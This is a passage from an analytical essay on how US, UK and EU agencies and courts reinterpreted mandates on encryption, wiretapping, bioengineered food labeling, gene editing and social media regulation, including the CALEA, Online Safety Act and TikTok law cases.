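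The encryption itself was strong. A Skipjack key had 80 bits, 24 more than a key under the older Data Encryption Standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so Skipjack had 2²⁴, or about 16 million, times as many. A panel of outside cryptographers assumed that the cost of computing halves every eighteen months. They concluded that it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as breaking the old standard did then. They also found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a faster method.

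NIST adopted the technology as a voluntary standard in February 1994. Three months later, Kammer told the Senate that the two agencies had complied with the Act's "spirit and intent". He argued that the Act let NIST draw on the NSA's work, and that using the world's best cryptographers made technical and economic sense. He added that NSA mathematicians had just found a previously unknown weakness in another NIST standard, which NIST was correcting.

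That is a good defense of borrowing the mathematics, but not of the escrow. The standards' primary purpose under the House bill was to prevent loss, tampering, unauthorized disclosure and computer fraud. Kammer explained that the escrow was there to keep strong encryption from defeating wiretaps, and that Skipjack stayed classified partly so that nobody could build it without the escrow. Those aims may be sensible, but the bill did not give them to NIST, so with the escrow the agencies used a mandate to protect information partly for another purpose.

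NIST departed less from the Act than the chip's reputation suggests. The standard was voluntary even for federal agencies, and a tax office loses little if other federal officials can decrypt its calls under legal authority. Most of the public argument was about private citizens, over whom the Act gave NIST no power. The White House itself had announced the policy in April 1993, so NIST was following an elected president.

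### Extending the wiretap law to the internet

Digital networks were making calls harder to intercept, so in October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). It required telecommunications carriers to build networks on which a lawful wiretap would work, but gave the police no new authority to intercept calls.

The law defined a carrier as a company that transmits or switches communications for the public for a fee. It let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, add any service that replaced "a substantial portion" of local telephone service, if doing so was in the public interest. But the law excluded companies "insofar as" they provided information services, meaning ways of storing, processing or retrieving information "via telecommunications", such as electronic messaging.

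In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to broadband. CALEA exempts information services, and in 2002 the FCC had classified cable broadband as purely an information service under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which defines the term in almost the same way. In 2005 the FCC decided that CALEA could cover part of a service even if the rest was exempt. It ruled that CALEA covered the part of broadband that moves data, because that part had replaced the dial-up telephone connection, but not email storage or web hosting, which remained information services. The FCC also applied CALEA to internet telephony that connects with the ordinary phone network.

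Universities, libraries and technology companies challenged the order and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Under the doctrine of deference that then applied, the judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they thought another reading was better. (The Supreme Court has since ended that doctrine, as discussed in a later section.) Judge David Sentelle's majority opinion relied on two differences between CALEA and the 1996 law. CALEA had a clause for replacement services, which the 1996 law lacked, and it excluded companies only "insofar as" they provided information services, which implied that it could cover some of a company's services and not others.

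Judge Harry Edwards called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". He argued that information services, by definition, reach customers via telecommunications, so if the FCC regulates the telecommunications part separately, the exclusion for information services has nothing left to protect. The FCC gave email storage as an example of what the exclusion still covered, but Edwards said that storage considered apart from transmission isn't offered "via telecommunications" and so doesn't meet the definition. He accepted that the replacement clause could cover internet telephony, which did the same job as a telephone, but he objected to applying it to broadband and accused the FCC of amending the statute.

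Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, agreed with him. In CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*, Leahy says the decision stretched a law written for "the telephone system of 1994" to cover the internet. A sponsor's complaint twelve years after the vote is weak evidence of what Congress intended, but Leahy's matches an exclusion in the original text.

Opponents also doubted that police needed the change. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that American courts had issued only 8 orders for internet wiretaps in 2005, down from 12 in each of the two previous years. That figure could understate the need, since investigators may not seek an order they think a provider can't carry out.

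The 2005 reading did stretch the law. Edwards was right that it left the exclusion with very little effect, especially for a service that Congress had barely begun to think about in 1994. But Congress had also told the FCC to watch for services that replaced the telephone and bring them under the statute, which is an unusually broad power to update a law. If the FCC had never used it, CALEA would have covered fewer and fewer calls as they moved online. Internet telephony is well within that power, but broadband is a much closer case. The court upheld its inclusion largely because, under the law at the time, courts deferred to agencies in close cases.

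### One sentence, two readings

CALEA also contains a security rule, section 105. A carrier must ensure that any interception of communications, or access to call-identifying information, within its "switching premises" can be "activated only" with lawful authorization and the involvement of one of its employees. Call-identifying information is the signaling data that shows where a call comes from and goes.

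In 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, had broken into at least eight communications companies. Press reports indicated that the hackers had reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. On January 15, 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office, the FCC ruled, over two dissents, that section 105 requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). On November 20, under a new majority, the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind that ruling, in an order with the same title.

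| Words in section 105 | January reading | November reading |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" and "only" | Carriers must prevent all unauthorized interception, starting now | The FCC cannot enforce the duty until it makes rules |
| "any interception" | Hackers count as well as police | Only communications caught in transit count, so theft of stored data does not |
| "call-identifying information" | Carriers must block all unauthorized access to it | The term is narrow and does not cover all of a company's data |
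| "within its switching premises" | Carriers need good security across the whole company, because attackers can enter anywhere | The duty stops at the switching premises |

The January reading is stronger on who might be doing the intercepting, because the word "any" has no obvious exception for foreign hackers. The FCC also pointed to earlier House and Senate bills, which had limited the duty to "court ordered or lawfully authorized" interceptions. Congress removed those words from before "interception" and passed the broader version. Members may have had a reason other than broadening the duty, but the November order did not address the deletion.

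The November reading is closer to the text on where the duty applies. Congress wrote "within its switching premises", while the January ruling at one point described a duty to prevent unauthorized access anywhere in carriers' networks. The FCC argued in January that a well-protected switch is still vulnerable if hackers can reach it through the billing department's computers. That is some reason to read section 105 as requiring precautions elsewhere, but only so far as they protect the switching equipment.

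The argument about stored data holds for interception but not for access to call-identifying information, and Section 105 of CALEA covers both. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the matter read "intercept" to mean acquiring a communication while it is in transit, and CALEA takes its definition from the statute they were interpreting. The word "access" has no such limit, so a hacker who takes records of who called whom from a carrier's switching equipment may breach the access provision without intercepting anything.

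Neither side emphasized the word "activated". It suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of someone switching on a wiretap, which is a reason not to read the section as a general cybersecurity code. But the word also describes fairly well what a hacker inside a carrier's wiretap system could do.

The November majority's point about enforcement is serious, but it concerns the FCC's powers more than the meaning of section 105. CALEA leaves direct enforcement to the courts, while the FCC can enforce rules it has made. If missing rules were the problem, the FCC could have made some. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, had proposed doing that with both parties involved, but the majority declined. It also withdrew the rules the January commission had proposed, before the public comment period began.

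In its January ruling, the FCC claimed more than the sentence supports. The November order corrected that but described section 105 as requiring carriers "to allow lawful wiretaps", which is a requirement of a different part of CALEA. The sentence supports a reading between the two, in which carriers must take whatever precautions are needed to keep intruders from activating wiretaps or reaching call data in the switching equipment. The FCC's older rules under section 105 remain, but the majority chose to rely on voluntary cooperation for the wider problem. Carriers told the FCC that they had sped up security updates, tightened access controls and begun sharing more information about threats. Gomez called such promises "handshake agreements without teeth".

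Congress did not amend section 105 between January and November, but the commission's membership changed. Brendan Carr, who had dissented in January, was chairman by November. The reversal therefore reflects both an election result and a legal argument, which makes it hard to classify as agency drift or coalition drift.

### Britain's power to scan private messages

In the United Kingdom, ministers announced a narrow reading of the Online Safety Act 2023 before it had passed. The Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse material, even in private messages. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. To comply, they would probably have to check messages on users' phones before encrypting them. WhatsApp and Signal both threatened to leave the country rather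 than weaken their encryption.

On September 6, 2023, Lord Parkinson, the minister handling the bill in the House of Lords, said that Ofcom could issue such an order only where it was "technically feasible" and where the technology had met minimum standards of accuracy. Many newspapers reported this as a retreat. The government replied that its position had not changed, and it left the power in the bill.

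This differs from the drift described so far because members heard the minister's explanation before the bill became law, and Ofcom may use the power but does not have to. British courts can also consult a clear ministerial statement when a statute is ambiguous. The weakness is that the meaning of the minister's phrase "technically feasible" depends on who applies it. An engineer might say that scanning on phones is feasible today because software can do it, while a cryptographer might answer that no method can do it without giving up the privacy that encryption promises.

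Officials can also delay because the Act requires several steps in sequence. Before Ofcom can require anyone to use a technology, it must advise on accuracy standards, the government must approve and publish them, and the technology must then be accredited. Ofcom opened its consultation on the standards in December 2024, fourteen months after the Act became law.

### Who gains from a new reading

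In the United States, the reinterpretations that lasted had influential backers. The NSA negotiated the 1989 memorandum itself. Three law enforcement agencies petitioned for the broadband extension, and three trade associations representing wireless, cable and telephone companies petitioned the FCC to drop the January 2025 ruling. EPIC joined the 2006 lawsuit against the broadband extension and defended the January 2025 ruling, and its side lost both times.

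Because of the 2005 extension, broadband companies count as carriers under CALEA and must keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. The extension would also have brought them under the security duty of January 2025, but that duty no longer applies, at least in its broad form. Police have kept their access and carriers have avoided a cost, while customers bear more of the risk that someone else will use the same access.

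In most of these cases, the winners seem to have prevailed because they controlled something the government could not easily replace, not simply because they were security agencies or big companies. NIST needed the NSA's mathematicians, and the FCC needed carriers to repair networks that only they ran. In Britain, ministers did not want to explain to voters why WhatsApp had gone, and the government's reading favored messaging companies and their users over police and child-protection groups.

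## What did agencies do with mandates on biotechnology?

In July 2016 Congress ordered the Department of Agriculture to write a national rule requiring food companies to disclose "bioengineered" food. The department's rule exempted most highly refined foods, such as cooking oil from engineered crops, and in 2025 an appeals court held that the department had misread the statute. Congress had written that statute recently and specifically for bioengineered food. For most of biotechnology, American agencies had instead applied laws on plant pests, food additives and animal drugs that Congress passed before anyone could engineer a crop.

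### What Congress asked for

The 2016 Act applies to a food that "contains genetic material that has been modified" through recombinant DNA techniques, which join pieces of DNA in a laboratory. The change must also be one that conventional breeding could not produce and that does not occur in nature. Congress settled some other points itself, such as exempting restaurants and providing that meat does not count as bioengineered merely because the animal ate engineered feed. It left others to the department, including what "amounts" of a bioengineered substance a food must contain to count as bioengineered.

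In return, Congress protected companies from state labeling laws by overriding them. Three states had passed such laws, according to the Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026). (The center is an advocacy group whose lawyers later challenged the department's rule.) The department took the override to cover state labels for all genetically engineered food, including food outside the federal definition. On that reading, no state could require a label on a food that the department left out.

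Congress gave the department two years to finish the rule, but the department took about five months longer. The center says it had to sue to get the rule finished.

### A bag of beet sugar

Most American sugar beets are genetically engineered to survive a weedkiller. Factories slice the beets, soak the sugar out in hot water, then purify and crystallize it, which removes nearly all of the plant's DNA. The Act covers the sugar only if it still contains modified genetic material, and a few fragments of modified DNA are enough.

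In its 2018 proposal, USDA invited comments on two readings of the Act. Under the first, refined products contained no modified genetic material because common tests could not find any. Under the second, the Act covered everything made from engineered crops. USDA adopted the first reading, with some changes, in its final rule, the *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018). The rule copies Congress's definition almost word for word, then adds that food counts as containing no modified genetic material if that material is "not detectable".

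A sugar company could meet this condition, and leave the label off the bag, by testing its sugar. It could also do so by validating its refining process once, showing that the process made modified DNA undetectable. It could then stop testing as long as it kept records and did not significantly change the process.

The second reading is also hard to reconcile with the text, since it would cover sugar with no DNA left in it. But Congress extended the mandate to "any food that may be bioengineered", which gives that reading some support.

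Senators knew about the problem before they voted. In June 2016 the Food and Drug Administration warned in technical comments that the word "contains" would probably leave out oil from engineered soybeans, because the oil has no genetic material. Days later the Department of Agriculture's general counsel wrote to Senator Debbie Stabenow, who had negotiated the bill, that the bill gave the department authority to cover refined oils and sugars. Both sides can therefore find support in the record. The letter makes the department's later position harder to defend, though having authority to cover a food does not oblige the department to cover it.

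### Why "not detectable" does not mean "does not contain"

Plaintiffs with money at stake rarely challenge an agency for narrowing its mandate, but Natural Grocers did. The chain of 162 stores tries not to sell engineered food, and it had to pay to trace refined ingredients itself because the labels did not identify them. It sued in 2020 with other retailers and campaign groups. Two sugar-beet associations and the American Farm Bureau Federation joined the case to defend the rule.

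In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel unanimously held the exemption unlawful. The judges gave "contain" its dictionary meaning, "to have within," and reasoned that a substance can be present even if a particular test cannot detect it.

The department answered that the law does not demand certainty. It argued that courts decide most civil disputes on what is more likely than not, so a company that shows its sugar has no detectable modified DNA has, for legal purposes, shown that it has none. That argument depends on the tests being sensitive enough to make absence the likelier explanation, and the judges found reasons in the department's own rule to doubt that they were. The department had recognized that a test might not be "sufficiently sensitive", but it never defined how sensitive a test had to be. Every test also has a limit of detection, below which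 modified DNA can be present but undetected. And a refinery could keep relying on an old validation after better tests appeared, because the rule required a new one only when the process changed. The department insisted that companies would generally have to use the better tests, but it could not point to any words in the rule that required this.

An agency could easily make the same mistake with the imaginary law on testing AI systems. If the law covered systems with a dangerous capability, and the agency exempted every system in which a standard test found none, a weaker test would leave fewer systems covered.

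Congress had let the department require and audit company records, and a sugar company's records show which beets it bought. That power weakens the practical argument for the exemption, which is that inspectors can't enforce a label by testing for something undetectable.

### The power the department did not use

The department's best argument relied on its power to set "amounts". If it can decide how much modified material makes a food bioengineered, it can set that amount at the level a good test can detect. Suppose the best available test can detect as little as 10 imaginary units of modified DNA in sugar, and a later test can detect as little as 1. The table assumes that the department keeps its threshold at 10.

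| Modified DNA in the sugar | Congress's definition alone | The 2018 rule | A threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No label | No label | No label |
| 2 units, before the better test | Label | No label | No label |
| 2 units, after the better test | Label | No label, if the refinery validated its process earlier | No label |
| 20 units | Label | Label | Label |

The last two columns match, so the department could have reached much the same result lawfully. The plaintiffs disagreed, arguing that the power to set an amount only let the department add foods to the definition or, at most, excuse accidental traces. The judges rejected both readings. Congress's definition has no minimum, so any trace already counts and setting an amount can only remove foods. The judges also found nothing in the text that limited this power to accidental traces.

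But the judges could not uphold the 2018 exemption on this ground. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court held that courts may uphold an agency's discretionary choice only for the reasons the agency gave when it made it. The department had defended the exemption only as the plain meaning of the Act. It had used the "amounts" power elsewhere in the rule, to excuse engineered material that made up no more than 5 percent of an ingredient and was "inadvertent or technically unavoidable", for example because of cross-pollination. It had rejected a similar allowance for engineered ingredients that companies use on purpose.

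In 2026 the government's lawyers called the error "minor" and told the district court that the department could adopt the same rule again, the law firm Wiley reported in *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline Takes Shape* (2026). They are right that the result could be the same, but if the department sets a threshold, it has to choose a number and explain why shoppers don't need to know about food below it. It will probably also have to explain why it now excuses deliberate use after refusing to in 2018. The department avoided defending the exemption as its own choice by presenting it as something Congress had already decided.

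The stakes may be large. The Center for Food Safety says highly processed products make up about 70 percent of all engineered food ingredients, though this figure comes from an advocacy group.

### A confusing name and an unreadable code

The plaintiffs also objected to the word "bioengineered", which some shoppers found less clear than "genetically engineered" or "GMO". The department had reasoned that the familiar terms might cover more techniques than the Act did. The plaintiffs lost on this point because Congress had expressly let the department decide whether any "similar term" could be used.

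The dispute over QR codes was harder. Congress let manufacturers choose between printed text, a symbol and an electronic link, but it suspected that links might not work for shoppers and ordered a study. If shoppers lacked sufficient access, the department had to "provide additional and comparable options to access" the disclosure. The consulting firm Deloitte carried out the study, and the department concluded from it that access was insufficient. The department then added a fourth option, a number that shoppers could text, but left the QR-code option unchanged. It argued that Congress had required an electronic option and that the department had no authority to remove it.

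The department was right that it couldn't abolish the electronic option. But letting some manufacturers print a text-message number instead did not help a shopper who could not use the QR code on another manufacturer's package. In 2022 the district judge, James Donato, held that the department had to fix the electronic option, for instance by adding text-message instructions, and could not create a stand-alone fourth option. He left both provisions in force, though, while the department revised them.

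The department did not appeal those findings, so the Ninth Circuit took them as settled and considered only the remedy. The judges accepted that companies needed time to change their labels but saw no reason to let them use the unlawful options until the department finished rewriting its rule, so they told Donato to set an end date.

On August 3, 2026, Judge Donato set a deadline of January 1, 2028, for changing the two digital provisions and the exemption of undetectable material, according to Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026). He refused the department's request for another year on the digital options. The 2018 rule stays in force until the deadline, more than seven years after the plaintiffs sued.

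If the department has not replaced the exemption by that date, Congress's definition will apply with no detection threshold, although a separate exclusion for incidental additives will remain. The department told the court it expected to finish a new definition by the end of 2026, but by late August, Haynes Boone noted, it had not yet sent even a proposal to the White House for review. Delay used to suit the companies that benefited from the exemption, but they now have a reason to want the department to finish on time.

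### Treating engineered crops as possible pests

Congress had given agencies no new instructions for most other uses of gene technology. In 1986 the Reagan White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, a policy under which agencies would regulate engineered products mainly through existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration applied its law on food additives to engineered food. It later treated the altered DNA inside an engineered animal as an animal drug, because Congress had defined drugs to include articles intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body. The Environmental Protection Agency took responsibility for regulating plants that make their own pesticides.

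The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered crops in general, relying largely on a 1957 law against plant pests. A tomato is not a pest, so the department based its authority on the way scientists engineered plants. They often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumors in plants by inserting its own DNA into them. Scientists removed the tumor-causing genes and used the bacterium to deliver the genes they wanted. Under the department's 1987 rule, an engineered plant needed permission for field trials and transport if the plant itself, the source of its new DNA or the organism that delivered it belonged to a listed group of plant pests. A tomato engineered with *Agrobacterium* therefore came under the rule, even though the altered bacterium could no longer cause tumors. A developer could petition for "nonregulated status" by showing that the plant was unlikely to pose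 a pest risk. The weedkiller-resistant sugar beet went through this process.

The rule covered an engineered plant only if its developer had used a plant pest or DNA from one. Scientists could also engineer plants without pests, using a gene gun, which fires DNA-coated metal particles into cells. In 2011 the department concluded that the rule did not cover a weedkiller-resistant lawn grass that Scotts had made this way, because the company had used no plant pest and no pest DNA. Five years later it reached the same conclusion about a mushroom that researchers had edited to brown more slowly. The grass might have raised the same concerns about weeds spreading whichever method Scotts had used, so the rule was separating plants by how they were made, which had little to do with their risk.

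In 2020 the department replaced this trigger with one based mainly on the plant's new trait and how that trait worked, which brought in some plants that the old rule had missed. But it exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could also have produced, such as the deletion of a stretch of DNA, and let developers decide for themselves whether their plants qualified.

On December 2, 2024, Donato, the judge in the food-labeling case, struck down the revision in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack*. He found that the department had not adequately explained its exemptions and had not explained why it left out its separate power over noxious weeds, which its earlier proposals had said it should use. The ruling restored the old rule and its petition process. In August 2026 the department's own research service was petitioning for nonregulated status for a plum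 tree engineered to bloom early and almost continuously (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition to Deregulate Early Juvenile Blooming and Near-Continuous*).

The 1987 rule stretched its statute further than anything in the food-labeling rule did, but it is harder to call drift. Congress had decided in 2016 that a food counts if it contains modified material, and the department replaced that condition with a different one. The 1987 rule contradicted no such decision, because Congress had decided nothing about engineered plants when it passed the plant-pest law in 1957. Congress also rewrote that law in 2000 without ending the practice, which is weak evidence of approval but does show that the department was not hiding what it did.

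When a mandate is old and general, courts have less specific text to compare a rule with. The Ninth Circuit could compare the department's condition with the word "contains" and find that they differed. Donato's objections in 2024 were mostly about missing explanations, so a better-explained rule with similar exemptions might survive. An agency that stretches an old law can act years before the legislature does, and American regulators had a working system for engineered crops soon after the first field trials. But the resulting rule depends on whatever link officials could find between the new technology and the old statute, and engineers can break that link unintentionally.

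### When a court does the reinterpreting

A 2001 European Union directive, written before the gene-editing tool CRISPR existed, requires a risk assessment and authorization before anyone releases a genetically modified organism. It exempts organisms made by "mutagenesis", which means altering an organism's own DNA without inserting foreign DNA. In 2001 that mostly meant exposing seeds or plant cells to radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. From 2012, CRISPR let scientists make a chosen change at a chosen place in the DNA. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups argued in the French courts that the exemption should not cover plants edited this way, and the French judges referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

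On July 25, 2018, the Court ruled that the exemption covered only methods of mutagenesis with a long safety record, which excluded gene editing because it was too new. The Court relied on the directive's preamble, which said that the law should not cover techniques that had conventionally been used in a number of applications and had a long safety record. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court, had recommended the opposite reading. He argued that the legislature had not limited the exemption to methods that existed in 2001, and had instead required that developers not use recombinant DNA molecules.

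Bobek's reading is closer to the wording of the exemption, but the Court's fits better with the reason legislators gave for it in the preamble. They adopted the preamble together with the rest of the directive, so it deserves more weight than a speech or committee report. The result was still odd, because a plant with many random mutations from radiation could be exempt, while a plant with one deliberate edit could not, even if a breeder might have found the same mutation by chance.

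In 2019, national governments asked the Commission to study the problem. In 2021 it concluded that the law was not fit for some of the new techniques, and in July 2023 it proposed a separate regulation for plants. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in December 2025. Under the deal, authorities would treat edited plants much like conventional ones if the changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Other edited plants would stay under the rules for genetically modified organisms.

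The negotiators also agreed that plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce known insecticides should stay under the stricter rules, even if conventional breeding could have produced the same change. Neither the Court nor Bobek could have derived this exception from the 2001 text.

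## What did governments and regulators do with mandates on social media?

Many of the biotechnology disputes arose because the laws were older than the products, but British and American legislators wrote their recent social media laws with existing companies in mind. In Britain, the main dispute over how to interpret them was about the word "or".

### One word in Schedule 11

The Online Safety Act requires every service it covers to deal with illegal material, and to protect children if they are likely to use the service. Services in Category 1 have further duties. For example, they must let adults filter out legal material about suicide or self-harm, offer them a way to verify their identity, and enforce their own terms of service. The Act requires the secretary of state, the minister in charge, to set the conditions for Category 1 in regulations after taking advice from the regulator,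 Ofcom.

Under an earlier version of the Online Safety Bill, a service could enter Category 1 only if it met two conditions, one on its number of users and one on its functionalities, meaning what it lets users do. In *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill*, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) warned that this would leave out small sites devoted to hatred and harassment. On July 19, 2023, Baroness Morgan, a former minister, persuaded the House of Lords to change "and" to "or", so that meeting one condition could be enough.

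The amended rule is in paragraph 1(4) of Schedule 11 to the UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023*. It lets services qualify by meeting conditions "in any specified combination", as long as they meet "at least one specified condition about number of users or functionality". Each phrase matters:

- "Specified" means written in the minister's regulations, so the Act alone puts no service in Category 1.
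- "Any specified combination" lets the minister create several routes into the category, each with its own conditions.
- "At least one" rules out a route based only on something else, such as a company's business model.
- "Or" allows a route with no minimum number of users, which "and" had ruled out.

The amendment left two related provisions unchanged. Paragraph 1(1) requires conditions on "each of" users, functionalities and other characteristics, so the regulations must still set a user number somewhere. Under paragraph 1(5), the minister "must take into account" the effect of users and functionalities on "how easily, quickly and widely" content spreads. Under the original bill, ministers had to consider the risk of harm to adults instead, but the government changed this while the bill was going through Parliament. Parliament therefore allowed any one set of conditions to omit size, but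 required ministers to consider how content spreads, which depends heavily on size.

Ministers understood the effect of the change they had accepted. In Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), the official record of the Commons debate, the minister Paul Scully says that the secretary of state will have "the discretion" to use the number of users, functionalities or both. The government also adjusted another clause because a service could now enter Category 1 "without meeting any condition based on user numbers". Alex Davies-Jones, speaking for the Labour opposition, welcomed the move towards "a risk-based approach" and said that harmful sites such as 4chan could otherwise have been missed.

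### How the user number came back

In February 2024 Ofcom recommended two routes into Category 1, each with a minimum number of users. The first was for services with more than 34 million UK users, about half the population, and a content recommender system (software that influences which posts people see). The second lowered the (UK) user threshold to 7 million but added a requirement that users be able to forward or reshare posts.

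Ofcom's *Categorisation* (2024) states that the regulator was "required to recommend a user number threshold". Because of paragraph 1(1), the regulations as a whole had to include one, but the Act did not require it in every route. Ofcom could have recommended a third route without a user number, but it rejected that option in a single paragraph, reasoning that when two services have the same features, content spreads more slowly and less widely on the smaller one.

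Ofcom acknowledged that it had found little research on how content spreads, and none that identified a number of users at which the spread changed noticeably. It assumed that content spreads more widely as the number of users grows, and chose thresholds of 34 million and 7 million users by "regulatory judgement".

Michelle Donelan, the Conservative secretary of state, asked Ofcom to explain that judgment. Dawes (2024), Ofcom's chief executive, replied that the second route would catch an estimated 16 services at a threshold of either 7 million or 5 million users, and 25 at 2 million. Ofcom could therefore have cut the threshold from 7 million to 2 million and added only nine services. The estimates stopped at 2 million, so they did not cover small forums.

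Labour won the election in July 2024, and in December its secretary of state, Peter Kyle, adopted Ofcom's recommendations, which led to the UK Government's threshold regulations (2025). Kyle (2024) explained that the Act now directed him to consider the spread of content instead of the risk of harm. He also wanted thresholds that were based on evidence and avoided unintended consequences, and he wanted the extra duties in force soon. In its explanatory memorandum, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that the amendment had made it possible to set a threshold without a user number, and that the government had not done so.

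Schedule 11 gave Ofcom's one paragraph more weight than the word "advice" suggests. It made agreeing with Ofcom easier for Kyle than disagreeing, because a minister has to publish an explanation only when departing from the advice in a material way. It also bars ministers from changing the regulations later without new research from Ofcom, except to correct mistakes.

### A small forum devoted to self-harm

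Imagine a forum devoted to self-harm, with 40,000 monthly UK users, a recommender system and a button for resharing posts.

| Version of the rule | Can the forum be in Category 1? |
|---|---|
| The bill before the amendment | Only if the minister sets a user threshold below 40,000 |
| The Act as passed | Yes, if the minister creates a suitable route, with or without a user number |
| The 2025 regulations | No, because it would need more than 7 million users, or 175 times as many |

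Under the regulations, the forum must still tackle illegal content, such as posts that intentionally encourage suicide or serious self-harm. It must also protect children if they are likely to use it. But it doesn't have to give adults tools to avoid legal posts about self-harm, or publish the safety reports that Ofcom can require from categorised services.

It is hard to define a route that would catch this forum and little else. A knitting forum could run on the same software, with the same recommender system and button, so a condition about functionalities alone would catch both. Baroness Jones, who defended the regulations for the government in the Lords, warned that such a route could bring in hundreds of small, low-risk services. The minister may add conditions about a service's "characteristics", which include its user base, business model and governance, but Jones said the government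 had not found a workable one. She added that the minister could not hand the choice to Ofcom or to coroners. Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, did not accept that the government's lawyers could not draft a suitable rule.

Jones's better argument, in Hansard's record of the Lords debate (2025), was that Category 1 duties would achieve little on a forum that exists to promote self-harm. Such a forum has no rule against self-harm material to enforce, and a filter doesn't help people who came looking for it. This is persuasive for the hypothetical forum but less so for a smaller service with a mixed audience, where some users would want the filter. Lord Russell gave the example of Telegram, a messaging app that members of the extremist group 764 had used to spread their material to Britain. He argued that such a group can do serious harm without reaching many people.

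### Did ministers have the power?

Ministers contradicted each other about what the Act allowed. In a Commons committee, the minister Feryal Clark said that the secretary of state "does not have the power to include" small but risky services. Three weeks later, Jones told the Lords that the government had an "option to set threshold combinations without a user number" and had decided against it. Jones was right, and the UK Government (2024) had written the same in its impact assessment. Another minister, Vallance (2025), had already corrected his own statement that Parliament had approved Category 1 "for large sites with many users".

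Morgan argued that a minister who "must take into account" the spread of content may also consider other things. She was right, and Kyle could have given more weight to harm. Baroness Kidron, who had understood the amendment as an instruction to the regulator, went further and accused Ofcom and the government of "cherry-picking" the parts of the Act that suited them. The text doesn't support her reading of the amendment. It says that services "may" qualify through any combination the minister chooses, and Scully had called this a discretion. Kyle didn't break a rule, but he also didn't use a power that Parliament had created for sites like the imaginary forum.

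The Commons approved the regulations by 320 votes to 178, according to Beyond the Vote (2025). On February 24, 2025, the Lords voted 86–55 for Clement-Jones's motion (2025) regretting the regulations. The motion had no legal effect, and the Lords then let the regulations pass. Parliament consented to the narrower rule under pressure, because members could not add the missing route themselves and rejecting the regulations would also have delayed the extra duties for the largest platforms.

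### Large but harmless

A test based on size can also cover services that almost nobody considers dangerous. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, feared that Category 1 would make the encyclopedia unmanageable. The Act would let users who had verified their identity block unverified users from interacting with their posts. On Wikipedia, a verified vandal might then stop volunteers from correcting a false article. Wikimedia argued that it could lose about three-quarters of its British audience, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

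The High Court dismissed Wikimedia's challenge to the regulations in August 2025, in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The judge rejected all four of Wikimedia's arguments but said his ruling did not give the government a "green light" to significantly impede Wikipedia's operations, according to MLex's *Wikipedia loses UK categorization challenge to Online Safety Act* (2025). He added that if Wikipedia entered Category 1 and could not operate, the minister should consider amending the regulations or exempting some kinds of service.

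Wikipedia avoided Category 1 in the end. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* puts it only on a list of "emerging" services, which have no additional duties. Wikipedia has far more than 7 million UK users, so Ofcom presumably decided it lacked a feature the second route requires. The register puts eleven services in Category 1, including Reddit, TikTok, WhatsApp and Roblox. It does not list Telegram in any category. It lists ChatGPT's search feature as a large search engine, but Ofcom says this doesn't settle whether the search duties apply to the rest of the chatbot.

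Ofcom first expected to publish the register by the end of 2024, then in summer 2025. When it published the register in 2026, it was still consulting on most of the extra duties, including the filters for adults and the option to verify identity. Kyle had taken Ofcom's advice unchanged partly because he wanted to move quickly, but this did not produce a quick result.

### The TikTok law and the president

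In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which was aimed at one app, TikTok. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could use the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to gather Americans' data or influence what they saw. From January 19, 2025, the Act barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless ByteDance had sold it. The maximum penalty was $5,000 for each user a company helped to reach the app, or about $850 billion for a company that served all of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users.

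Under the Act, the president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that there was a path to a sale, that the parties had made significant progress, and that binding legal agreements were in place. President Joe Biden made no such certification. The Supreme Court upheld the Act without a dissent on January 17, 2025, and the ban took effect on January 19. Biden's administration had said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who took office on January 20.

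Trump did not certify a sale either. He ordered the attorney general not to enforce the Act, and then renewed the order several times.

| Date of executive order | No enforcement until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

The orders alone gave companies limited protection, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty and a later attorney general could have sued Apple or Google over what they did in 2025. The first order therefore directed the attorney general to send the companies letters stating that they had broken no law and faced no liability. The Justice Department released the letters in July 2025 after a freedom of information request. In them, Attorney General Pam Bondi went further and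 told companies that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against them.

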